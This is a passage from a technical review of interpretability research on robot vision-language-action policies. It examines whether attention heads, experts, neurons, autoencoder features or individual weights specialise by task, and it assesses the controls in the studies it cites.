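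The researchers then compared where each head attends with the words its output corresponds to. Heads in the first layer attend to the dots and carry features such as colour and shape. Some heads in layers 18 to 24 attend to the image and output number words. Others, in late layers, attend little to the image but carry a count that closely matches the model's final answer. An attention map would make these late heads look irrelevant to a visual task.

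The matched images control well for everything except the count, but they don't show how a head compares with randomly chosen heads, and the main text gives no random-head control. In a separate test, Che and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and listed the 20 most important heads for each of several tasks. The list for counting had a Jaccard index above 33 percent with the lists for tasks that require reasoning, which means at least 10 shared heads, compared with about 0.5 for two random lists. A robot policy built on such a model could therefore start with heads that several of its tasks already share.

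#### Which heads become visual?

A vision-language model may inherit its heads' specialisation from the language model it is built on. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) scored the heads of nine vision-language models by how much attention they give to the image and how narrowly they focus it. The scores had a correlation above 0.8 between variants built on the same language model, but below 0.1 between model families.

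We can conclude little from the low correlation, because head numbers don't correspond across independently trained models. The high correlation is more informative, because training on images can't by itself make the same head numbers visual in two different models. The shared language model probably influenced which heads became visual, but Bi and colleagues did not measure the heads before and after visual training.

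They checked that the heads matter by removing the 20 top-scoring heads in the first third of the layers in two LLaVA models. This lowered scores on three benchmarks by 20 to 30 points, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers lowered them by 2 to 4 points.

### What robot training changes

Heads in π0's action expert can't inherit a role from PaliGemma, because the expert is initialised from scratch. They may still depend on the roles of heads in the backbone. Mitra and colleagues write that heads in a VLA "naturally specialize", but it is unclear from this whether they do so before or during robot training.

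Sun, Xia and colleagues show that pretrained attention layers can be useful for control. They compared two action modules with the same architecture, one with random starting weights and one with weights copied from the last layers of the language model. After both were trained on robot data, the copied version succeeded in 79.8 percent of episodes and the random one in 72.7 percent, a difference due only to the starting weights. The copied version also attended more to the instruction. The experiment tested the whole module, and the researchers caution that it doesn't prove why copying helps. When they used flow matching, the copied version did 2.2 points worse, but that comparison also changed the type of layer.

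No one seems to have published a comparison of individual heads in a VLA before and after robot training. The closest work is *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), which compares π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, before and after fine-tuning on DROID. It examines the vectors that the feed-forward layers add to the model's computation, and which output tokens those vectors favour. Nearly all of the largest changes involved action tokens. Preferences among these tokens became less even after fine-tuning, with some favoured much more than others. Common words from the DROID instructions appeared only 1.2 times as often as before. But π0-FAST was already a robot policy before this fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show what happened when a vision-language model first learned to act.

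*VLA-Adapter* (2025) explains its results by suggesting that robot pretraining adapts the features in a backbone's last layer to actions, but it doesn't measure any heads. The study of parameter redundancy by Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared head weights before and after robot training, but a large change in a head's weights doesn't show what the head did before or after.

Work on BERT suggests that attention patterns alone would be a poor basis for the comparison. Prasanna and colleagues found that the mix of attention patterns changed little during fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues found much weaker dissociation between tasks when they froze the same kind of model and trained only its output layers. Fine-tuning may therefore change which heads a task needs without much changing where those heads attend.

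### A before-and-after comparison

Separating the possible sources of a head's role requires several models with the same architecture and the same robot data:

| Model | Starting weights | Robot training | If the role appears here, it does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | Pretrained | None | Robot training |
| Single-task policies | PaliGemma | One task each | Training on several tasks |
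| Policy from scratch | Random | All tasks | Vision-language pretraining |
| Standard policy | PaliGemma | All tasks | (the finding to explain) |

For the backbone of π0, the first part needs no robot episodes. The backbone receives only images and instructions, so PaliGemma and the trained policy can process the same inputs. The experimenter would run the earlier mug-and-marker test on both models and record how much each of the 144 heads changes its attention and its output when the instruction changes. Because robot training starts from PaliGemma's weights, a head's label should refer to the same head in both models. If the same heads respond to the change in both, the policy's heads probably inherited that response from PaliGemma.

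PaliGemma can't control a robot, so the experimenter can't measure its success rate before robot training. One alternative is to restore the selected heads' original PaliGemma weights in the trained policy. Because the heads share keys and values, the experimenter would restore only each head's query matrix and its slice of the output projection. If zeroing the heads makes the robot fail at mug tasks but restoring their old weights doesn't, the tasks need the heads but not the changes robot training made to those weights. If restoring the weights does cause failures, the heads may have learned something essential during robot training, or their old weights may no longer fit the retrained layers around them. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers would help distinguish these explanations.

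The policy trained from scratch is the hardest to interpret. It has to learn visual features from robot data alone, so it may succeed much less often than the standard policy. If it has no mug head, poor training could be the reason. It would be fairer to compare it with an earlier checkpoint of the standard policy that succeeds about as often.

With four tasks and five seeds, the comparison requires 30 training runs: 20 for the single-task policies and five for each of the other two kinds. This would take a lot of compute with π0. A smaller policy such as SmolVLA would be more practical, and its own vision-language model would replace PaliGemma in the comparison.

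## Training heads and experts to specialise

Designers can assign roles to heads before training instead of searching for specialised heads in a trained policy. They do this mainly because a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations may rely on features that happen to accompany the right action, such as the background, and because training on one task can undo what the policy learned for another when many tasks share the same weights. Robotic Steering and HeadLight instead retrain selected heads, building on roles those heads already have.

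### Guided heads for objects, skills and depth

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedVLA*, add heads with assigned roles to π0's action expert. They keep the expert's original attention and add a second branch beside it:

$$\text{Attn}(x) = \text{Attn}_{\text{main}}(x) + Z\,\text{Attn}_{\text{guided}}(x)$$

The guided branch starts as a copy of the pretrained attention weights. The matrix $Z$ starts at zero, so the policy initially behaves exactly as before and the guided heads gain influence during training.

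One group of guided heads learns to attend to the object that matters at the moment. Let $\bar{a}_{ik}$ be the attention from action token $i$ to token $k$, averaged over these heads, and let $M_k$ be 1 for image patches that show the object and 0 for all other tokens. The loss is

$$m_i = \sum_k \bar{a}_{ik} M_k, \qquad L_{\text{object}} = -\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} \log m_i$$

where $Q$ is the set of action tokens. The quantity $m_i$ is the attention mass on the object. A mass of 25 percent gives a loss of about 1.4, and a mass of 84 percent gives 0.17. Attention to the instruction or to a start marker counts against the heads just as much as attention to the background, but they can attend to any part of the object.

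The object is the next thing the robot has to grasp or, once it is holding something, the destination. A vision-language model points to it in the first frame of each stage, a tracking model follows it through the video, and a person checks the result. These heads therefore learn the same role as the target head that Park and colleagues found in π0.5.

Another group of heads learns to recognise skills such as picking and placing. A linear classifier uses the average output of these heads to predict which skills the coming actions involve, and its errors train both the classifier and the heads. The depth heads need no loss of their own because they can attend only to features from Depth Anything 3, a frozen model that estimates distances from an image. Their specialisation is built into the architecture, like that of the GR00T heads that cannot attend to the instruction.

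All three roles are functions that many tasks share. GuidedVLA has no head for a single task.

### What the unguided policy attends to

Jia and colleagues also measured the same quantities in π0 without guidance. Its action tokens put 26.5 percent of their attention on the relevant object and the gripper. On a stricter measure of attention to the object, π0 scored 8.1 percent and GuidedVLA 84.0 percent. A linear classifier trained on π0's action features identified the current skill with 48.4 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing among three skills. They conclude that the unguided action expert captures neither factor reliably.

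The 26.5 percent of attention that falls on the object and gripper is better than it sounds. With three cameras, an action token in π0 can attend to 867 tokens. If the object and gripper cover 30 of them, uniform attention would put 3.5 percent there, so the measured share is nearly eight times chance. The loss averages attention over heads. If the measurement does too, it could also hide a specialised head.

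Similarly, the skill classifier uses features averaged over heads and layers, which could hide a clear signal in a few of them. The researchers write that some unguided heads sometimes attend to relevant regions, but that which heads do so varies between scenes. Scoring each head separately across many scenes would show whether any head does so consistently.

### Each head alone and all together

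Jia and colleagues trained each version separately on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, then tested it on the altered scenes and instructions of LIBERO-Plus. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Guided heads | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0) | 77.7 | 74.1 | 61.4 | 60.1 | 68.2 |
| Object | 80.6 | 82.5 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 73.4 |
| Skill | 79.8 | 78.9 | 68.9 | 62.7 | 72.5 |
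| Depth | 81.4 | 79.0 | 65.4 | 61.8 | 71.7 |
| All three | 84.0 | 80.9 | 70.8 | 66.2 | 75.4 |

Object heads help most on the Object suite and skill heads help most on the Goal suite. This pattern resembles a double dissociation and is some sign of specialisation. But every kind of head helps on every suite, and the differences between kinds are smaller than the gain they share. On the Object suite, for example, the least helpful kind adds 4.8 points and object heads add 8.4.

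The gains also overlap. Separately, the three kinds of head raise the overall score by 5.2, 4.3 and 3.5 points, which sum to 13.0, but together they raise it by only 7.2. Part of each gain may therefore come from something the versions share, such as the extra branch. On reworded instructions, the full model did not improve on π0 (62.6 percent against 63.1), although depth heads alone reached 65.8.

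The full model uses guided heads only in the third quarter of the layers, which worked best of the five placements Jia and colleagues tried on this benchmark. The other four scored between 73.8 and 74.4 percent, so the choice of layers explains little of the improvement.

Average success on eight RoboTwin tasks, with 100 trials each, rose from 77.4 percent to 86.8 with object heads, 85.0 with skill heads, 86.4 with depth heads and 90.6 with all three. The largest gain was on pressing a bell, which the researchers attribute to better control of height. Depth heads raised success there from 35 to 63 percent, but object heads raised it to 62, so the gain is not specific to depth. Depth heads also lowered success at lifting a pot from 92 to 82 percent.

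The researchers then ran six tasks on two real two-armed robots, under normal conditions, with distracting objects and under coloured light. They tested each kind of head alone only on the two tasks expected to need it. Combining the three conditions gives 120 trials per cell, with success again in percent:

| Tasks | π0 | Matching heads only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting produce, placing a beaker (object) | 55 | 61 | 73 |
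| Stacking bowls, stacking beakers (depth) | 53 | 66 | 78 |
| Cleaning a table, setting up a beaker for heating (skill) | 50 | 60 | 71 |

The full model beats π0 by about three to four standard errors in each row. The matching heads account for only a third to a half of that advantage, so even tasks chosen to depend on one factor benefit from heads for the others. These results can't show a dissociation, because no policy with only one kind of head was tested on the tasks for the other factors.

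### Head quality and success

To test whether better heads cause better control, Jia and colleagues trained versions of their model whose object heads had to put a set share of their attention on the object. On LIBERO-Plus scenes with altered layouts, success rose from 61.3 percent when that share was 25 percent to 74.6 percent when it was 100 percent. Forcing the skill classifier's accuracy up from 25 to 100 percent raised success from 66.2 to 72.9 percent. These figures come from the paper's main text and match its project page, but a caption in the paper gives different endpoints.

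Because the researchers set the quality themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing policies. But π0 without guidance scored 69.6 percent on the same scenes, with about the same share of attention on the object as the version that scored 61.3 percent, so attention mass alone can't explain the 8-point gap. Holding attention down to a fixed share may itself harm the policy, and the rise would then be larger than the actual benefit of guidance.

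The same problem affects the depth heads. Replacing their depth features with noise cut success from 76.7 to 15.6 percent, far below the 69.6 percent that π0 achieves with no depth heads. Most of the drop therefore comes from the damage done by the noise, and only about seven points could be the benefit of depth.

### Regions and Gaussian targets

The object loss rewards attention anywhere on the object. As an alternative, Jia and colleagues trained the heads to match a Gaussian distribution, which is highest at the object's centre and fades outwards. On three RoboTwin tasks, the policies compare as follows, in percent:

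| Training | Hammer a block | Press bell | Empty a bin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guided heads (π0) | 78 | 35 | 89 | 67.33 |
| Gaussian target | 89 | 40 | 87 | 72.00 |
| Object region | 94 | 62 | 94 | 83.33 |

Both guided versions use the same labels to train attention on the same objects, so the 11-point gap must come from how the loss uses those labels. A plausible reason is that the centre of an object is often not the best place to attend to. To lift a mug by its handle, a robot needs information about the handle, and the Gaussian target penalises heads that concentrate there.

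Success also depends on how a specialised head is connected. When the researchers added the output of the same object heads directly, without the matrix that starts at zero, average success was 64.00 percent, slightly below that of π0 with no guided heads.

These differences are larger than sampling error, but retraining could also change the results considerably. Depth heads scored 83.00 percent on these tasks with the small version of Depth Anything 3, 69.67 with the medium version and 82.00 with the large one. Model size doesn't obviously explain why the medium version did so much worse than both others, so the drop may come from variation between training runs. If so, an 11-point gap between two single runs is weak evidence.

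### Routing to experts

In a mixture of experts, a small network called a router selects which experts process each input. The experts are parts of the policy, usually feed-forward networks rather than attention heads. Unlike attention heads, which run on every input, experts run only when the router selects them, so the router's choices directly record which experts each task uses.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-ACT*, add 64 experts to the encoder layers of ACT, a small transformer policy. The router receives the joint positions, a learned vector for the task and the average of the image tokens, and gives each expert a score $h_i$. The four experts with the highest scores process all image tokens from that moment, and the layer combines their outputs:

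$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top 4}} e^{h_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i \in \text{top 4}} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Extra loss terms encourage the router to use all experts equally and push the experts' weights apart. The router could learn to select experts by task, because it receives the task vector, or by stage of movement, because it also receives the joint positions and images. Guo and colleagues say the experts specialise by task, but they don't report which experts the router selects for which tasks.

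The complete policy succeeded in 62.0 percent of trials across 16 RoboTwin tasks, compared with 44.6 for ordinary ACT and 56.9 for π0. It also includes two changes to the decoder, the part that generates actions. One adjusts the decoder's action queries to the task, and the other gives the decoder access to visual features from earlier layers. The researchers tested several combinations:

| Routing | Adjusted to task | Earlier visual features | Success (%) |
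|---|---|---|---|
| No (ACT enlarged to the same size) | No | No | 48.5 |
| Yes | No | No | 50.1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 53.1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 58.8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 62.0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | not tested |

Without the decoder changes, the routed model beats an ordinary model of the same size by 1.6 points, less than one standard error. Testing the combination in the last row, which has not been done, would show how removing the routing affects the complete policy's performance. Routing may help more once the decoder has information about the task, but the decoder changes might also work just as well without routing.

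Success rates on individual tasks changed much more than the average. The model with routing and no decoder changes succeeded at handing over a block 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 for the enlarged ACT, but at pressing an alarm clock only 44 percent of the time, compared with 76. Routing may help some tasks at the expense of others, though a second training run might produce a different pattern.

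#### Experts for skills

A policy described by Hao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Abstracting Robot Manipulation Skills via Mixture-of-Experts Diffusion Policies*, uses eight experts that each control one direction of movement. The policy builds each action as a sum:

$$a_t = \sum_{i=1}^{8} g_{t,i}\, z_{t,i}\, b_i(s_t)$$

A network computes orthogonal directions $b_i$ from the current state $s_t$, which includes the task's number. Expert $i$ determines how far to move in its direction ($z_{t,i}$), and the router determines that expert's weight ($g_{t,i}$). On RoboTwin, the policy runs an average of only 2.3 of the eight experts at a time.

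Training also discourages the router from switching often. Before seeing the data, the model expects the router's weights at each step to be

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t] = \frac{\kappa\, g_{t-1} + \alpha_0 \vartheta}{\kappa + \alpha_0}$$

where $\vartheta$ describes how much the policy uses each expert overall. With the paper's settings ($\kappa = 20$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$), the expected weights are 98 percent the previous weights and 2 percent the overall usage.

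Plots of the router's weights show that the experts correspond to skills that several tasks share. Some experts move the left arm and others the right. Some are active while an arm travels, and others when a gripper closes or opens. The design favours this division because each expert has its own direction of movement and the router changes slowly. But it doesn't require different tasks to share experts. The router is given the task, so it could have assigned each task its own experts.

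Hao and colleagues tested this reuse by freezing the experts and retraining only the router on two new combinations of familiar tasks, such as putting a bottle into a cabinet. With ten demonstrations per task, the policy averaged 30 percent success, compared with 25 percent for an earlier mixture-of-experts policy. The gap is only slightly more than one standard error.

In the main test on six RoboTwin tasks, the policy succeeded in 54 percent of episodes. Letting the router switch freely reduced this to 44 percent, and replacing the changing directions with fixed ones reduced it to 40 percent. The version that scored 44 percent still had a router, so its result doesn't show the effect of removing routing. Three other policies without experts reached 37 to 42 percent after the researchers enlarged them to about 300 million parameters, compared with 259 million for the routed policy, so size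 alone doesn't explain the routed policy's advantage. The way it represents movements might, and testing a single network that used the same changing directions would separate that explanation from routing.

### Conflicting gradients and task masks

Guo and colleagues motivate their experts by arguing that different tasks can push shared weights in conflicting directions. Suppose $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of two tasks' losses with respect to the shared weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ on task A changes task B's loss by about

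$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B = -\eta \sum_i g_{A,i}\, g_{B,i}$$

If the sum is negative, improving task A makes task B worse. The negative terms come from the weights that cause the conflict. With $g_A = (2, 1, -1)$ and $g_B = (-3, 1, -1)$, the terms are −6, 1 and 1, so the first weight causes all of the conflict.

A task mask removes such conflicts by giving each task its own subset of the shared weights. If task B stops using the first weight, only the other two terms remain, and a step on task A now helps task B. In practice, removing a weight also changes the gradients of the others, so the masks have to keep changing during training. *HarmoDT* (2024), an early example, learns a mask for each task in a transformer trained on recorded behaviour, and it improved multi-task performance on MetaWorld.

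Conflict between gradients is some evidence that two tasks share weights, because the dot product of their gradients would be zero if they used entirely separate ones. But conflict doesn't show how much they share or whether the sharing does harm. When training on the sum of two tasks' losses converges, their gradients add up to zero, so $g_A = -g_B$. The two gradients then point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero, however well the policy performs. Masks divide individual weights rather than whole heads, so two tasks with different masks may still use all the same heads.

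### Do ordinary policies lack specialised heads?

Even if assigning roles improves a policy, ordinary policies might still have specialised heads. Those heads might be too weak or unreliable, or a policy might have a good target head and benefit from a second one. The improvement might also come from extra parameters, extra supervision or better features.

Both mixture-of-experts studies control for extra parameters by testing enlarged policies. GuidedVLA's comparison between regions and Gaussian targets also controls for them, since both versions add the same object heads. GuidedVLA's main control for extra supervision is a version that trains all heads on all three factors at once. Jia and colleagues report that this version consistently did worse than separate heads, so the supervision works better when each factor has its own heads. However, the shared version may be a weak baseline,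 because heads that must all concentrate on the object have little attention left for anything else. The same guided branch trained only to imitate the demonstrations would be a fairer comparison.

The most likely alternative explanation for the depth heads' gains is that they receive information π0 never had. A fair control would give the same depth features to ordinary heads. The researchers instead added depth heads to Spatial Forcing, a policy that already learns from a 3D model. Success on a cluttered stacking task rose from 35 to 50 percent, so the heads contribute something beyond what the policy learned from the 3D model, but the gain could still come from the additional depth features.

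None of these controls examines the ordinary policy's own heads. Park and colleagues examined the heads of π0.5, a close relative of π0, and found one that follows the target without being trained to. Ordinary policies may therefore already have specialised heads, even though imposing specialisation helps.

GuidedVLA could also be used to test the scoring methods from earlier sections, because its designers know which heads they trained for which role. An experimenter could run each method on it and check whether the method picks out the object and skill heads. If a method misses them, its failure to find specialised heads in π0 is weak evidence that π0 has none. Removing each kind of guided head from the finished policy would show whether the robot needs it, since the original heads might be able to do the same work.

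## Looking below the head: neurons, features and weights

A search for specialised heads can also fail because a policy's task-specific structure doesn't line up with its heads. In π0, each head outputs 256 numbers per token, enough to carry several signals at once. Suppose a head's output is

$$z = s_{\text{mug}}\,u_{\text{mug}} + s_{\text{drawer}}\,u_{\text{drawer}}$$

where the two $u$ are different directions and each $s$ gives the strength of one signal. Zeroing the head removes both signals, so the robot fails at mug tasks and drawer tasks alike. The head then looks general, although it carries a separate signal for each kind of task.

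One signal can also be spread over several heads. Its strength along a direction $u$ in a layer's attention output is

$$u \cdot \sum_h O_h z_h = \sum_h u \cdot O_h z_h$$

If eight heads contribute equally to a signal, removing one weakens it by an eighth, which may not change the movement. Two earlier results are consistent with this kind of sharing. In the small regression model, three heads served two tasks, and Mitra and colleagues found that task information is spread over most of the heads they tested.

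Researchers call such a direction a feature. The usual explanation for why features don't match single coordinates is that a policy represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about whole layers, but a head with 256 coordinates could also have too few.

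### Neurons that match words

Each transformer layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately after the heads have moved information between tokens. Its output is a weighted sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Neuron $i$ adds a fixed vector $w_i$, scaled by an activation $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues compare each $w_i$ with the vectors that the model uses to choose output words. For example, the vector of one neuron in OpenVLA is close to those for five variants of "up". To steer the robot, they pick a group of neurons whose vectors match related words and hold those neurons' activations at a constant value while the policy runs.

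They first tested this in OpenVLA, which has about 352,000 such neurons, on ten long LIBERO tasks with ten episodes each. Groups of 10 or 20 "fast" neurons made the gripper move 28 percent further on average than groups of "slow" neurons. This figure doesn't compare either group with the unmodified policy or with random neurons, so it doesn't show which group changed the speed. The researchers also don't report how often the robot still completed its tasks.

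In the test of direction, activating "up" neurons in the first half of the network, the second half or all of it produced average displacements along the y-axis of 0.007, 0.086 and 0.098, so the later neurons had most of the effect. If this is the simulator's own y-axis, it is horizontal, and the result would show that activating these neurons moves the arm, but not that it moves the arm up.

The tests on a real UR5 arm have better controls. The researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, but whose instructions mentioned neither. They then activated six neurons at a time and compared the result with activating six random neurons, leaving the policy unmodified, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction. Over ten episodes per condition, the "low" neurons gave the lowest path for a toy penguin, and the random neurons changed little. In the speed test,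 the arm executed only the unmodified policy's commands while the researchers recorded what the altered versions predicted. The "slow" neurons gave the smallest predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect in either test.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried the method on another robot arm, controlled by π0.5. They told the robot to approach "the chips" and activated six neurons for "red" or "yellow". The results overlapped with those for random neurons, while naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. One possible reason is that π0-FAST produces its movement tokens in the same network that contains the neurons, whereas π0.5's backbone affects movement only through keys and values. It may also be harder to control which target the robot chooses this way than to change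 how it moves.

Häon and colleagues also compared PaliGemma with π0 and found recognisable word patterns in a similar share of neurons before and after robot training. This suggests that π0 kept much of its pretrained vocabulary, though the overall rates don't show whether any particular neuron kept its meaning.

None of these experiments tests task specificity. The label "slow" describes a way of moving that could apply to every task, and the researchers did not check whether activating a "slow" neuron affected some tasks more than others.

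### Features tied to events

A sparse autoencoder finds features without assuming that each one matches a neuron. It is a small network trained to reconstruct an activation vector $h$ from a few directions out of a large set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $z_i$ is its activity, which is zero for most features at any given moment. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature does.

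Jin and colleagues use timing to do this. They recorded 50 episodes of each LIBERO task with OpenVLA and π0.5, then trained autoencoders on individual tokens at several layers. Grant and colleagues had found that tokens had to be processed separately to preserve a policy's actions.

Next, they reduced the gripper's path to the fewest points that straight lines could connect without straying far from the original path. This left four to seven points per episode, often near a grasp or a release. They grouped similar moments from different episodes of the same task and counted a group as an event if it occurred in at least half of those episodes.

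A feature scores highly if its activity jumps, drops or briefly spikes within five steps of an event. For example, a feature that switches on when the gripper closes on a bowl would score well, but one that is equally active throughout the episode would score zero, even if that activity is strong.

To test a feature, the researchers scale its activity by a factor $\alpha$ during the episode:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\, z_i d_i$$

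Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The table shows average success rates (%) across the four LIBERO suites after removing one feature at a time. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Where | Nothing removed | Linked to events | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
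| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, features whose activity is timed to events matter more than their activity level alone would suggest. But in π0.5's action expert, ablating the most active features does at least as much damage as ablating the event-linked ones, so event timing doesn't help identify important features there.

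No single feature seems to matter much in π0.5's backbone, but removing 16 random features together at the first layer cut success on the Goal suite from 98 to 8 percent. Doing the same at layer 16 had almost no effect. Testing features one at a time, like testing heads one at a time, can therefore miss effects that appear only when several are removed together.

#### Why strong interventions fail

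Removing a single feature can take the action expert from near-perfect to zero success, possibly because the removal is a very large change. In the equation, the size of the edit grows with the feature's activity, so removing a feature that is always highly active pushes the policy far from any state that occurred in training.

To check whether the direction of a change matters as well as its size, Jin and colleagues made equally large changes in other directions. They used a milder setting ($\alpha = 0.6$) at layer 17 of the action expert, with 200 episodes per condition. Success fell from 99 percent to 77 percent with the event-linked feature, 79.5 percent with a direction found by principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which data vary most), and 89 percent with one chosen from a set of random directions. Changes of this size therefore did considerable damage in all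 three directions, and the autoencoder's feature was barely more damaging than the direction from principal component analysis, a much simpler method.

The damage also builds up during an episode. On 12 tasks, the researchers used only starting positions from which the unmodified policy succeeded. Removing a feature throughout the episode cut the success rate to 17 percent, while removing it for only the 30 steps before the expected completion cut it to 71 percent.

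The autoencoder itself can introduce errors. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without removing any feature, success fell from 68 to 35 percent at the last layer and almost to zero at three earlier layers. The reconstruction captured at least 91 percent of the variance at every layer, but even a small error can make OpenVLA pick the wrong one of its 256 bins for part of a movement. The arm then often stops, and the policy stays stuck because its camera image no longer changes. The experiments in the table avoid this problem because they keep the original activation and add only the change that editing a feature makes to the reconstruction.

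Milder interventions can change the movement without causing failure. When one feature was amplified by half, the robot lifted a bowl 6 centimetres higher and succeeded in all 30 trials, though that feature came from the random selection. In a later test, amplifying a different, event-linked feature made the robot lift a bowl only about 1 centimetre higher than normal, or 2 centimetres higher than with a random feature. Amplifying it under an unrelated instruction did not produce the lift. The feature can adjust a movement that the policy is already making, but there is no evidence that it can start one.

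#### Does a feature serve one task?

Jin and colleagues come close to the heads-by-tasks experiment that nobody has run on a VLA. They took 30 events from LIBERO's long tasks and selected the highest-scoring feature for each. They then suppressed that feature on the task the event came from and on a different task, with 15 starting positions each. These are the drops in success, in percentage points:

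| Policy | Task that supplied the feature | Other task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| π0.5 | 24.0 | 26.9 |

The confidence intervals make it unlikely that features harm their own task by more than about 7 extra points in OpenVLA, or 2 in π0.5. The researchers conclude that many of these features serve movements common to several tasks, such as reaching and grasping.

But the selection method makes this result more likely. It picks features that respond strongly to one task's events without checking whether they respond just as strongly to events in other tasks, so features needed in every task can top every list. The proposed heads-by-tasks experiment avoids this problem by subtracting each head's average score on the other tasks. The figures are also averages over 30 features, which could hide a few that serve only one task.

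Ahmed and colleagues report more precise interventions. They name a feature after a fact about the robot or its next movement, such as "gripper closing next", only if that fact is true at least 90 percent of the time when the feature is active and the name also holds in new episodes. None of OpenVLA's neurons met this standard, even though Häon and colleagues had matched some of them to words. For 12 of 14 movements, holding a named feature at a high value moved OpenVLA's arm in the named way in at least 92 percent of steps, compared with at most 25 percent normally. Using random directions instead had little effect.

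In π0.5, however, the feature named for movement along $+x$ reduced that movement from 36 to 6 percent of steps. A feature named for when it is active can therefore have the opposite effect to the one its name implies.

These results don't settle how many features are task-specific. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues keep a feature's name only if it also holds on a task left out of the search, so a feature active in only one task could not pass. They report that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that most features respond to a narrow set of episodes or scenes, and classed at most one in ten as general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging all tokens before training the autoencoder.

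A single autoencoder feature can also be too small a unit. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a gripper variable that an autoencoder splits into two features, one for each side of the gripper. The paper instead uses blocks of three directions as features. In 60 trials, the researchers changed features at the word for the requested object so that the robot would fetch a different one. The robot put the substitute into the basket 93 percent of the time with blocks and 75 percent with ordinary features. Blocks have an advantage because each has three adjustable numbers, but both results show that editing a few features, which represent objects rather than tasks, can change the target for a whole episode.

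### Masks over individual weights

Weights are the smallest unit. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) examines which weights a trained network needs for each task. The model is a small Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action. It is not a transformer and has no attention heads. In the simulator HoloOcean, it steers an underwater vehicle towards a chosen species, such as a crab or an octopus, represented by a coloured square. A simpler version in the grid world MiniGrid collects objects of a chosen colour.

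The network receives the task as a list of inputs, one per target, in which the chosen target is 1 and the others are 0. The researchers freeze the weights $w$ and learn a mask $m$ for each task, which keeps or removes each weight:

$$w'_i = w_i m_i, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\left[(Q - Q_{\text{masked}})^2\right] + \lambda \sum_i p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is a trainable number between 0 and 1, and the mask keeps weight $i$ if $p_i$ exceeds 0.5. The first part of the loss keeps the masked network's estimates close to those of the original network. The second penalises keeping weights, so training removes those that contribute little to the task.

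| Share of weights (%) | MiniGrid | HoloOcean |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the masks | 12.8 | 33.4 |
| Of the rest, kept for every task | 96.8 | 98.2 |
| Of the rest, kept for one task only | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Of the weights kept for one task, attached to the task inputs | 81 | 85 |

The last row largely follows from the way the network receives the task. When the target is a crab, the octopus input is zero, so the weights attached to that input have no effect and the mask can remove them without changing the output. The crab input's weights are useful only when the target is a crab. If the task inputs are left out, only about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the remaining weights are specific to one task.

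This suggests extensive sharing, but the exact amount depends on the penalty $\lambda$. A stronger penalty would remove more weights and might leave less overlap between tasks. Two tasks may also keep the same weight but use it differently. The tasks are very similar, since all involve navigating to a coloured object.

In MiniGrid, the masked networks generally did best on their own task, although the one for blue objects was less consistent. In HoloOcean, the original network had learned a poor policy that performed about equally on all tasks, and masking it for one task did not clearly harm the others, so the HoloOcean masks are weak evidence of specialisation. The experiment shows only that the kept weights are enough for a task. The researchers leave removing the task-input weights from the full network to future work, so they haven't shown that the tasks need those weights. Learning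 each mask several times from different starting values would show how repeatable the 1.5 percent figure is.

### Comparing the units

| Unit | Main cost | What happens under intervention | Evidence on task specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Many robot episodes | Selected groups can matter far more than random ones | No heads-by-tasks test in a VLA |
| Neurons | Little preparation, since word matching needs no training | Some control of speed and height, but colour steering did no better than random | Not tested |
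| Autoencoder features | Recorded episodes and a few GPU-hours per autoencoder, plus robot tests | Large effects, though other directions can do similar damage | Similar harm to a feature's own task and another task |
| Weights | One mask per task, with a trainable number for every weight | Masked networks mostly keep their performance, but nobody removed only the task-specific weights | About 1.5 percent specific to one task in a small Q-network |

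Finding smaller units does not always take more computation. Matching neurons to words takes less than training an autoencoder, but it only works where the model has a vocabulary. π0.5's action expert has none because it outputs continuous movements. Masking π0.5's weights would mean training about 3.3 billion numbers for each task, as many as in full fine-tuning.

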